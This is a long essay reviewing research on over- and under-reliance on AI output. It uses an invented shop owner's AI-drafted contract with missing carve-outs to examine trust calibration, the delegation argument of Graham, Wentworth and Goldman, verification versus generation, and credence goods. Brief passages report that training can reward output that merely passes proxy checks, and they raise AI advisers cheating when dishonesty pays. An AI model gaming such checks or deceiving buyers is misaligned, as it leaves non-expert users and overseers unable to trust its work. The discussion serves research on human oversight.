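# Judging AI Output: Over-reliance, Under-reliance and the Risk of Delegating Work One Cannot Evaluate

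## What it means to judge AI work and rely on it

Anyone who asks an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a draft, an analysis or a computer program has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. They can err by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying this problem decades ago in autopilots and factory controllers. Researchers in computing, economics and education have since studied it in AI systems that write. Delegating a task means handing it to an AI system or a person and using the result. The result can be especially hard to judge because people often delegate work they do not know how to do themselves.

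### A contract with something missing

Suppose the owner of a small online shop hires a company to store its customer records. She asks an AI system for a contract and gets nine pages of numbered clauses in half a minute. One clause limits the storage company's liability to the fees the shop has paid so far. Such contracts usually include exceptions to this limit, called carve-outs, for leaked confidential information, fraud and infringement of intellectual property, but the draft has none. If the storage company leaks the customer list, the shop might recover only a few months' fees. Every sentence in the draft is grammatical and sensible, and the owner has not seen enough contracts to notice that the exceptions are missing.

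The owner is invented, but *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) describes the same omission in actual output from GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four small, cheap models tested. The models wrote close to 9,000 clauses, and each clause got the score of its worst defect, so that good style could not offset a legal fault. About 24% were ready to use, 36% were ambiguous or risky, and 23% were problematic or possibly unenforceable. These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user in late 2026, because each prompt targeted a known type of failure and stronger models exist. A panel of language models also did the scoring, and people reviewed only about a tenth of it.

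The owner can use the draft as is, which costs her nothing today, or she can check it first. She can also write a contract herself or pay a lawyer to write one, but then she gives up the saving that made the AI system attractive. Or she can decide not to proceed and keep the records on her own computer.

Checking the contract is the option the shop owner is least equipped for, because she needs a standard to check it against. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) draw on older research on marking for the idea that a judge needs both a standard and enough expertise to compare the work with it. They interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, who tended to delegate a task to AI when a textbook or marking scheme defined a correct result and they could apply that standard themselves. Nine accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or substantial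 help with them, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives, which set the standard a lesson plan has to meet. The teachers described their own practice, and nobody observed them working. The shop owner could use a list of the clauses a data-storage contract needs as her standard, if she had one and could recognise each clause.

Even experts can miss most of the errors in AI work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted faults in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught between a quarter and a third of the objective errors and about the same share of the omissions.

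A lawyer's own draft is not a safe benchmark either. The research project LegalBenchmarks.ai gave the same 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time and the best AI tool 73.3%. The best single lawyer reached 70%, about one task fewer than the best AI tool. When legal risk was high, general-purpose AI tools gave an explicit warning in 55% of outputs, and the lawyers never did. The lawyers were better at reading a client's intentions and combining facts from several documents, but an owner who rejects every AI draft on principle is still taking a risk.

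Whatever she does, she may not learn for years whether she was right. Joanna Goodman reports in the *Law Gazette* in June 2026 that Alex Smith of the software company iManage believes that opponents in court tend to expose a false citation, but that a mistake in a contract comes to light only when something goes wrong.

### Trust and reliance

The owner may feel confident in the AI system and still not sign, or may sign despite misgivings. Much of the research separates trust from reliance, as Lee and See (2004) proposed in *Trust in automation*. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produced.

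Lee and See distinguished trust from the other things that lead people to act, using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. They thought earlier definitions of trust, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable or as the state of being vulnerable, failed to make this distinction.

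Circumstances often prevent people's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. A business owner might sign an AI-drafted contract she distrusts because a storage company wants her signature by five o'clock. On another day she might trust the system but edit last year's contract herself because explaining the deal to the system would take longer. Lee and See list workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the automation and people's confidence in their own ability as factors that can make reliance differ from trust.

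Asking people how much they trust AI is a poor substitute for watching what they do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people relied on the advice when they should have.

### Accepting and rejecting

Set the quality of the draft against what the owner does with it, and there are four possible outcomes.

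| | She accepts the draft | She rejects the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The draft is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The draft is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. Appropriate reliance means telling right output from wrong and acting on the difference. A correct outcome is not enough to show appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts every output will be correct whenever the system is, without having judged anything. Some experimenters try to exclude such luck by recording a person's own answer first and counting only the cases in which the AI system's answer differs from it.

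The table simplifies in other ways. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that AI text can be partly right, or can answer a question that has no single right answer. They also count delegating a decision one ought to have kept as over-reliance, and people make that mistake before there is any output to accept. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) argues that because students and AI tools produce a text together over many rounds, reliance is a repertoire of different habits, which a comparison with the system's accuracy does not capture. This is a good objection for a student's essay, but it has less force for the contract, because the owner eventually signs or does not, and the carve-outs are either in the document or missing. "Wrong" there has to mean unfit for the purpose,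 so a contract without the carve-outs is wrong even if every other clause is fine.

An older vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. "Disuse" is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. "Abuse" occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it. It would be abuse in this sense if a large retailer dismissed its contracts lawyer, gave the sales team an AI drafting tool and made them answerable for the drafts. The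 sales team would then probably misuse the tool.

### Right on average and wrong about this one

Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fit a system or fail to. One is calibration, the match between how much a person trusts the system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Narayanan and Singh's panel rated 43% of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses as ready to use, against 9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. An owner who gives both models the same moderate trust because both are "AI" has poor resolution.

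Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. The four models did better on contracts with public bodies (32% of clauses ready to use) than on contracts with consumers (19%), so trust in a model's work on contracts in general is too broad. Time also matters, because a supplier can replace the model behind a product from one week to the next.

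Good calibration is easy to overrate. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 contracts for a baker and 100 for a printer, and in each batch 90 are sound and 10 lack a clause they need. Both owners correctly believe that nine in ten drafts are sound. Each can afford to send ten drafts to a lawyer who always finds a missing clause.

The baker cannot tell one draft from another, is 90% confident in each, and picks ten at random. On average, one of those ten is faulty, and the baker signs the other nine faulty contracts. The printer has handled more contracts and can sometimes recognize a weak one. Six of the ten drafts she picks are faulty, so she signs only four faulty contracts.

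The catch rate, the share of faulty drafts that a checker marks as faulty, is 10% for the baker and 60% for the printer. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound drafts that a checker marks as faulty, is 10% for the baker (9 out of 90) and about 4% for the printer (4 out of 90). The baker's two rates are equal, so the baker is no more likely to flag a faulty draft than a sound one, as would be expected from guessing.

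Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the printer's skill "discrimination". Psychologists who study how well people judge their own knowledge call it "resolution", a slightly different use of the word from Lee and See's. The paper examines the confidence of AI systems themselves, which matters to anyone who hopes to escape the baker's position by asking the system how sure it is. It simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. The model's confidence is well calibrated but, as is typical of published methods, separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. To bring its errors down to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

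People who read models' answers are worse at telling right ones from wrong ones than the models are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 participants read answers with ordinary explanations from three models and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, participants had more confidence in the right one about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. The models are old now, but most of the participants, like the shop owner, lacked expert knowledge of the subject.

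### Why polish has stopped helping

As of late 2026, AI systems can draft contracts and reports in seconds, carry out long tasks with little supervision, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, and passages with errors usually read as fluently as correct ones.

A reader with no legal knowledge could once use the surface of a document to guess at the quality of the rest. A person who misnumbered the clauses and misspelt the other party's name may well have been careless about liability too. An AI system produces clean numbering and confident prose whether or not the liability clause is sound, so these features do little to help the baker pick the right ten drafts.

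Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured a change of this kind in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify those that AI had probably helped to write. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among recent papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The finding is a correlation, and publication by June 2024, when the data end, is a rough measure of quality, though reviewers' scores at a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

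Readers may still treat complex or long text as a sign of quality. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that lay people who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers'. The model's text was also more complex, and participants may have preferred it because they took complexity for quality, but the experiments did not test that. Preferring the model's advice was also a mistake only if the advice was worse. The evidence on length is firmer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

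### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Philosophical arguments and economic models can show what follows if, say, a buyer cannot judge quality or checking a draft costs more than producing it, but someone has to observe people to establish how often those conditions hold.

Simulator studies let people work with automation long enough to grow used to it, while the experimenter decides when it fails, which makes causes easier to isolate. But monitoring an instrument panel is different from checking a nine-page contract, and a simulated crash doesn't put anyone's life at risk.

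Experiments with AI advice compare people's decisions with a known right answer, so researchers can count over-reliance and under-reliance directly. But, as Farooq and colleagues observe, this research leaves out work that has no known right answer, like a lesson plan. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 7 only simulated the AI system, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so the results apply more readily to the shop owner than to her lawyer.

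Tests of remedies use similar set-ups, comparing, for example, how people behave with and without a warning or an enforced pause. They can show that a remedy changes behaviour in the short run. A remedy that makes people reject more AI output, whether correct or not, will reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, so a fall in either is hard to interpret without measuring the other.

Studies of machine-assisted checking usually use faults the researchers already know about, because the catch rate can't be calculated without them. Readers can therefore only infer how the results apply to hard-to-supervise tasks, where there are no clear criteria for success and human judgement is systematically flawed.

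Workplace trials involve real staff and real consequences, but their results leave out errors that nobody noticed. Surveys record only what people say they do. Case reports show that a failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often, and they overrepresent failures that somebody was looking for. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court cases with AI-fabricated content, which Goodman cites, had 1,598 entries by 9 June 2026. False citations are found in court because judges and opposing lawyers look them up. Errors in contracts are less likely to be found, because most contracts are private and the storage company has no reason to tell the shop owner that her carve-outs are missing.

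## The argument that people cannot safely delegate what they cannot evaluate

The shop owner asked for a contract because she does not know how to write one, and for the same reason she did not notice that the carve-outs were missing. Some writers argue that anyone who lacks the knowledge to do a piece of work also lacks the knowledge to choose who or what should do it for them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this worry to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake one.

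A modern version has five premises.

1. A person who delegates work has to pick a good provider, or a good result, from those on offer.
2. In some fields, picking well takes much of the knowledge that doing the work takes.
3. Someone who delegates because they lack that knowledge therefore cannot pick well by inspecting the work.
4. Nothing else such a person can observe, such as price, awards or a confident manner, reliably separates good providers from bad ones.
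5. Someone who has picked badly will not find out, or will find out too late to choose again.

It follows that this person cannot safely delegate the work, however much they are willing to pay.

Under this conclusion, delegation can still turn out well by luck. The baker signed mostly sound contracts because most of the drafts were sound, but had no way of improving on that proportion.

### Ugly cars and smallpox

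In *Great Hackers* (2004), the programmer and investor Paul Graham described a company that hopes to make its products beautiful by hiring a great designer. If its managers have no taste, they cannot recognise one. They would need taste to judge a portfolio, and Graham thought that awards and previous jobs had more to do with fashion and networking than with ability. He called this the "design paradox" and used it to explain why American cars were, in his opinion, ugly. He believed that programming had the same problem, because people who are not good programmers cannot tell who is.

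The cars are a doubtful example. A reader of a later essay that quotes the passage objected that carmakers must design one shape that allows for fuel economy, crash safety, visibility and luggage space, so an ugly car may be a competent design given constraints its critics have not noticed. If that reader is right, Graham misjudged work outside his own field, and his mistake would support his principle.

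The later essay is *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) by John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Wentworth agreed with Graham about software, and thought that a startup without a technical founder usually produces bad software because nobody there can tell a good engineer from the many mediocre ones. His main example is from 1774, when smallpox reached Dorset. A dairy farmer there named Benjamin Jesty was safe because he had already had cowpox, a mild disease that dairy farmers knew protected against smallpox. His wife and two children had not had it, so he took them to a farm with an infected cow, scratched their arms and wiped pus into the scratches. They were mildly ill for a few days and never caught smallpox, though several waves of it passed through the town during their lives. In May of the same year, smallpox killed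 Louis XV of France, who could pay for any doctor in Europe. Wentworth argued that if the king had offered a fortune for protection, he could not have told Jesty from the quacks who would also have come forward, and his own physicians would probably have warned him against the farmer.

Louis XV's death from smallpox proves less than Wentworth wanted, because anyone can see whether a person has caught the disease. If the king had started ten years earlier, he could have paid for a trial that treated some volunteers by each available method and counted how many fell sick. Doctors were already inoculating people with smallpox itself, a riskier procedure than vaccination, and Louis XVI underwent it within weeks of his grandfather's death. But Louis XV had no way to judge a cure in the few days he had left. The example therefore shows how badly a buyer's ignorance can hurt when the decision has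 to come before the evidence.

Wentworth's advice is less gloomy than his title. He recommended reading a little about several points of view, trying things oneself, and looking at incentives. Jesty's willingness to risk his own family, for example, is a good sign. But Wentworth called these rules of thumb "leaky filters" and thought nothing fully replaces being an expert.

### A test that fakes can learn

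Even an imperfect test can greatly improve a non-expert's chances of choosing a genuine expert. Suppose 1,000 people offer to secure a company's website, and only 50 of them are genuine experts. The company's owner spends an evening reading about security and comes up with a few questions that 90% of the experts and 2% of the fakes answer well. Then 45 experts and 19 fakes pass, so a provider who passes has about a 70% chance of being genuine, compared with 5% for one picked at random.

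Now suppose the questions leak, the fakes learn the answers, and 30% of them pass. Then 285 fakes pass along with the same 45 experts, and the probability that someone who passes is an expert falls to about 14%, even though neither the owner nor the experts have become any worse.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general pattern:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (pass rate of genuine providers ÷ pass rate of fakes)

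| Genuine providers in the market | Genuine providers who pass | Fakes who pass | Chance that a provider who passes is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |

In the last row, half the providers are genuine, and the test that had become nearly useless works fairly well again. Wentworth's argument assumes that pretenders outnumber genuine providers. That may be a fair assumption for security consultants or for cures in 1774, but it is less obviously fair when someone asks a strong AI system for a routine document, because most of its output may be sound.

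The rise in the fakes' pass rate is also real. In the discussion under *What Money Cannot Buy*, one reader proposed that real experts can be recognized because they correct popular misconceptions, which a fake has no reason to do. Another replied that a whole class of snake-oil sellers poses as debunkers. A third added that many bad providers sincerely believe they are experts and will correct everybody with conviction.

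With AI systems, the pass rate can rise without anyone meaning to deceive. Developers train a model by rewarding output that passes a check, which only approximates what they want. Polish is one such check, and nearly every draft now passes it. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that write code, argues that training itself widens the gap between the check and what developers intend.

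### The client who does not know what to ask for

Wentworth applied the argument to AI in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He began with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

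The essay extends Graham's paradox, in which managers know what they want but cannot recognise who can supply it, to a client who does not know what to want. Wentworth expected this ignorance to be the main bottleneck whenever people outsource thinking they could not do themselves. An unscrupulous expert can hand over something that looks right and hide the problems. An honest one can misunderstand a muddled request, or ignore it and guess wrong about what the client would have preferred. The shop owner is a milder case because, although she cannot ask for carve-outs she has never heard of, a good lawyer would include them anyway, and a good AI system might too.

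Wentworth imagined somebody asking GPT-3, a model from 2020, whether people would be happy with the results of a plan the model had just proposed. GPT-3 would produce whatever text tended to follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with tools for examining the model's internal processing would correctly report that it was only predicting text and not trying to deceive anyone, and the person who asked would take this as a reason to trust the answer. Few people would make exactly this mistake now that developers train models to answer questions, and Wentworth himself expected real mistakes to be subtler. But his point about training still applies. If people who are not experts rate a model's answers, they cannot reliably reward expert thinking, because they can't tell it from a good imitation.

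He also argued that such clients usually cannot learn by trial and error, because they do not notice when something has gone wrong. His case depends heavily on this premise. He thought better interfaces could prevent some mistakes, but their designers have to know which ones to prevent.

Yet Wentworth did not claim that only full experts can delegate; he expected partial knowledge to help in proportion, so that a client who understands somewhat more will usually get somewhat better results. The arithmetic above fits this view, since an evening's reading helped a great deal as long as the fakes had not caught up.

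### Choosing between two experts

Philosophers have studied a narrower case, in which a layperson must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman called it the novice/2-expert problem. He ruled out becoming an expert as a solution, since novices rarely have time, and identified five sources of evidence they could use instead: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, the assessments of people who evaluate experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

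Novices find it hard to judge experts by their arguments because much of what an expert says is *esoteric*, Goldman's term for statements whose truth a novice cannot assess. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and may reasonably take this as a sign of greater knowledge, though Goldman warned that a quick, smooth performance can also come from coaching. Evidence that an expert's interests may bias their conclusions is easier to get. Goldman cited a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.

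His treatment of agreement is the most exact part of the paper. Suppose one expert has endorsed a claim and a second agrees. Her agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of the chance that she would agree if it were true to the chance that she would agree if it were false, given what the first expert said. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru says would agree in either case, so the ratio is one and the odds do not change, however many disciples there are. The ratio is also one for a follower who repeats only 40% of what the guru says, if she repeats falsehoods as readily as truths.

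The website owner could use this by adding independent tests. A provider who has passed the compromised test is genuine with a probability of 14%. If three more tests are each as weak as the first but independent of it and of one another, passing them one by one raises the probability to 32%, then 59%, then 81%. Three tests that only repeat the first leave it at 14%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument and thinks Goldman's formal case rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is right for followers who only repeat an expert's view, but real followers may do more than that, since someone who chose carefully which expert to follow has contributed a little judgement of her own.

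Goldman thought track records were probably the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, a non-expert can infer that the expert has real knowledge. Goldman described his conclusion as mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom.

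Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria often help. But he argues that to apply them well in a lasting dispute, a novice needs the expertise that the criteria were supposed to replace. For example, scientists properly depend on one another, so only someone who knows a field can judge whether its scientists depend on one another too much for their consensus to count. A well-prepared advocate will out-argue a genuine expert who is not a skilled debater, and people on both sides have credentials. In Levy's view, people can use the criteria to extend trust they already have, such as from a university to a professor it employs, but not to judge whether the original trust was sound.

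Levy mainly discusses disputes over climate change and Covid policy, and in some of these, organised groups work hard to look like experts. He admits that the criteria are somewhat useful for choosing between two mechanics, and most delegated work is more like that choice. A shop owner who trusts her country's system for licensing lawyers can also extend that trust to the lawyer down the street. Levy's argument is more damaging where people have no trusted institution to start from.

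### Whether checking is easier than producing

The argument assumes that judging work takes roughly as much knowledge as doing it. The main objection is that judging is often far easier. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes far longer to solve than to check. A large website takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 essay argued similarly that ideas are easier to understand than to invent. If they were not, the reviewer said, someone who had solved a hard problem would be no better able to convince people than someone who had not.

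Wentworth had already replied to this in a short 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He wrote that people who think checking is easier often have in mind P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. P is roughly the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. The conjecture, which most specialists believe, is that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make them easier to check than to solve. But NP contains only problems with proofs that are easy to check. Wentworth therefore argued that the conjecture suggests only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

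His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes running. This is easy to do, since a program that prints a word and stops will qualify, but checking the result is impossible in general because no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered in the comments with everyday examples. He said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and that he can tell whether software is useful to him more easily than he can write it. He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard to check. Someone asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall. If the pile delivered is 6.000001 inches tall, the customer can ask for a taller one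 instead of finding an instrument precise enough to measure it. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can send back one he can't follow.

Wentworth replied that sending work back is a poor defence against an adversary, who will look for work that seems clear but is wrong. He also pointed to "for all" claims, such as the claim that a piece of software is secure, which can be proved only by ruling out every vulnerability but disproved by finding one. He added that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Everyday experience of outsourcing is also a biased sample, because the work people outsource successfully tends to be easy to check.

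Christiano answered that if errors in papers carried the death penalty, nobody would be competent to write them either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching serious fraud. He agreed that finding a hole in software is hard, because the defender has to look everywhere an attacker could have hidden one. But confirming a hole is usually easy once somebody points to it, and AI systems could do the pointing. He asked for an example of a flaw that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once told where they were. Wentworth said that one would expect not to notice flaws that are hard to confirm even if they were common, and suggested juries as evidence that ordinary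 people cannot always follow a correct objection. Christiano's reply seems better where a claim can be tested, since a person who says that software has a hole can prove it by breaking in.

Other commenters corrected the complexity theory. P and NP are classes of problems, and "checking" in their definition means checking a proof of an answer, whereas Wentworth's producer hands over a program with no proof that it halts. If the client may choose what counts as a proof, checking can never be harder than producing, because the client can accept an empty page as the proof and check it by running the producer's method from scratch. A more practical client can require a proof with the program and reject any proof that is too hard to follow, or accept only programs that obviously halt because they contain no loops or recursive calls.

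Wentworth is right that checking is not easier in general, and he is right about "for all" claims. But his halting example is a poor model of delegation, because clients can usually set terms for what they will accept. Christiano's strategy of sending work back also works, but only for clients who can tell that something is unclear, and the shop owner can't, because the contract looks finished to her. "Nothing important is missing" is a claim about every clause a contract might need, and she has no list of them. If somebody tells her that the draft has no exception for leaked data, she can search its nine pages to confirm this, and she will probably understand why it matters after a short explanation. But as one commenter noted, she can confirm one flaw after another and still not know whether she has reached the last.

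A client can sometimes test for an ability the client lacks. In the comments under *What Money Cannot Buy*, a reader described a person who cannot tell a red ball from a green one and doubts that they differ. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks a friend whether he did. A friend who was guessing would have about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row. If the friend is right in enough rounds, the person has good evidence that the balls differ. Wentworth doubted that such methods extend far beyond computation to facts about the physical world or to matters of taste. He and the reader did not find a clear practical example.

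### Surgery, car repair and other credence goods

Another objection is that people routinely delegate work that few of them can evaluate, such as surgery, car repairs and legal advice. Economists call these *credence goods*, meaning goods or services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Levy gives the example of brake pads. If the car stops well with new pads, the driver can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. The seller can exploit this by doing more than the buyer needs, by doing less, or by charging for work never done. If the argument against delegation were right as it stands, these markets should barely function.

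Markets for credence goods, where buyers cannot judge what they need or whether the expert served them well, function with a good deal of waste. In a field experiment, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often, which suggests that money played a part, though some may honestly have read the case differently. The patient did not get significantly fewer of these recommendations when he appeared better informed. But most of the dentists told him that he needed nothing, even though he could not have contradicted them had they said otherwise. This fits the observation in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) that markets for credence goods often do better than economic theory predicts,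 partly because experts are more honest than self-interest requires and buyers are more trusting.

Honesty protects these buyers, and so do outcomes wherever a layperson can recognise success. Nguyen calls this a litmus test in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*. Anyone can test a self-described expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. The test can also cover a whole field. Nguyen cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's reasoning but trusts the profession because planes do not generally fall out of the sky, and that trust can extend to the sciences the engineers rely on. Litmus tests work just as well on AI output. Someone who asks for a program to sort her holiday photographs can see whether they are in order, but not whether the program also has a security hole. The shop owner's contract may have no visible outcome for years.

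An AI system's track record may be easier to check than a person's. A patient rarely sees a surgeon's results, and Goldman points out that a juror cannot collect the records of rival expert witnesses. An outside tester can give the same AI model thousands of tasks with known answers and publish its scores, much as LegalBenchmarks.ai did with contracts. The record is only useful if the tasks resemble the buyer's and the supplier has not changed the model since. It also describes an average, so the baker could not use it to tell which drafts were faulty. Testers cannot compile such a record for work that nobody knows how to grade.

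Liability makes a mistake expensive for the seller. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 936 participants in which sellers knew what buyers needed and buyers did not. Requiring sellers to provide a sufficient remedy made the market much more efficient. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect, and competition lowered prices without solving the problem. An AI model has no money or licence to lose. Its supplier has money, but how much of the risk the supplier bears depends on its terms and on the law. Liability applies most clearly to AI output when a person uses the model and is answerable to the buyer for the result, as when a lawyer drafts a contract with AI and signs off on it. Someone must still be able to show later that the work was bad.

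Licensing carries over less well to AI systems. A buyer who sees a licence knows that experts in the field have examined the practitioner and can stop her from practising. An AI system can pass the same examination, but examiners design the questions for people, and people who can answer them usually have other abilities that the examination doesn't test. An AI system may answer them without having those abilities. No professional body can strike it off, although regulators could in principle create something similar.

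Second opinions have become nearly free, and Goldman's ratio shows how much evidence they provide. Asking the same model twice is close to asking a guru and then a disciple. Asking two models from different companies is better, but they learned from much of the same text and may well share the same gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two lawyers who trained and practised separately. Disagreement may be more useful, because it gives the shop owner something specific to ask a person about. Criticism by AI systems and machine-checked proofs extend the same idea.

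The trust between buyers and human experts is harder to transfer to AI systems. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* tests whether AI experts stay honest when cheating is profitable and whether buyers trust them as much as they trust people. A mechanic who replaces good brake pads knows the work is unnecessary and may feel guilty about it. Someone using an AI system has to rely instead on how its developer trained it, which a layperson can't inspect either.

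Because of these protections, the argument is wrong in its general form. The shop owner can't evaluate contracts in general, but she can rely on the judgement of people who can. She can delegate her contract with reasonable safety if a lawyer who is answerable for it reads the draft, or if she has a list of necessary clauses that she can check it against. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much the checking costs and how much a leak would cost her.

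The argument does support a narrower claim, that people cannot safely delegate work and rely on their own inspection of it if they would not recognise its likely faults, no visible result will expose those faults in time to fix them, and nobody competent and independent of the provider has tested or will answer for work of that kind. Wentworth's example of alignment research is well chosen because it comes closer to meeting all three conditions than contracts or surgery do. Researchers do not agree on what a correct solution would look like, no AI system has a record of finding one, and a failure might become visible only after people had come to depend on the result.

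## Economic models of checking when drafts are cheap

When a lawyer took a day to draft a contract, paying a colleague to read it for an hour added little to the bill. An AI system drafts the contract in half a minute, so the hour of reading is now nearly the whole cost. Cheap drafts also let someone who can judge them well choose among several. Suppose an AI system succeeds at a difficult task half the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. With three attempts, a person who can recognise a good one succeeds 87.5% of the time, while a person who can't has to pick at random and still succeeds half the time, however many attempts they ask for. This advantage was worth little when each attempt took a day of paid work.

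### Prediction and judgement

Economists call two goods complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. When cars get cheaper, for example, people buy more petrol. The University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied this idea to AI before chatbots were common. They described AI as lowering the cost of prediction, and asked what happens to the human skills used alongside it.

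In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a doctor who predicts what each of two treatments would do, then weighs them in light of the patient's age, lifestyle and feelings about risk. They call this weighing "judgement". Machines make the doctor's skill at prediction less valuable, as they did skill at arithmetic. In a seminar reported in MIT IDE's *How AI can lead to better predictions*, Goldfarb said he expected judgement usually to become more valuable as machines took over more basic work.

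The formal version is more qualified. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) models a person choosing between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on circumstances. Judgement is the effort of finding out what those payoffs are. In the 2018 version, Agrawal and colleagues showed that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers it for others, and that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

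Judgement in this sense is different from checking. The shop owner can judge payoffs, since she knows roughly what a leak of her customer list would cost her, but she can't tell whether the contract protects her against that cost. The argument that judgement is a complement therefore does not by itself show that checking becomes more valuable.

### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, focus on checking. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can.) They expect AI systems that plan and act for themselves to take over much of the judgement that Agrawal and colleagues reserved for people, while the time of people who can check the results stays scarce. Someone who can judge one AI agent's work may be unable to judge the work of a hundred agents in the same afternoon.

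Their model compares two costs for every task in the economy:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power and reusable knowledge

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

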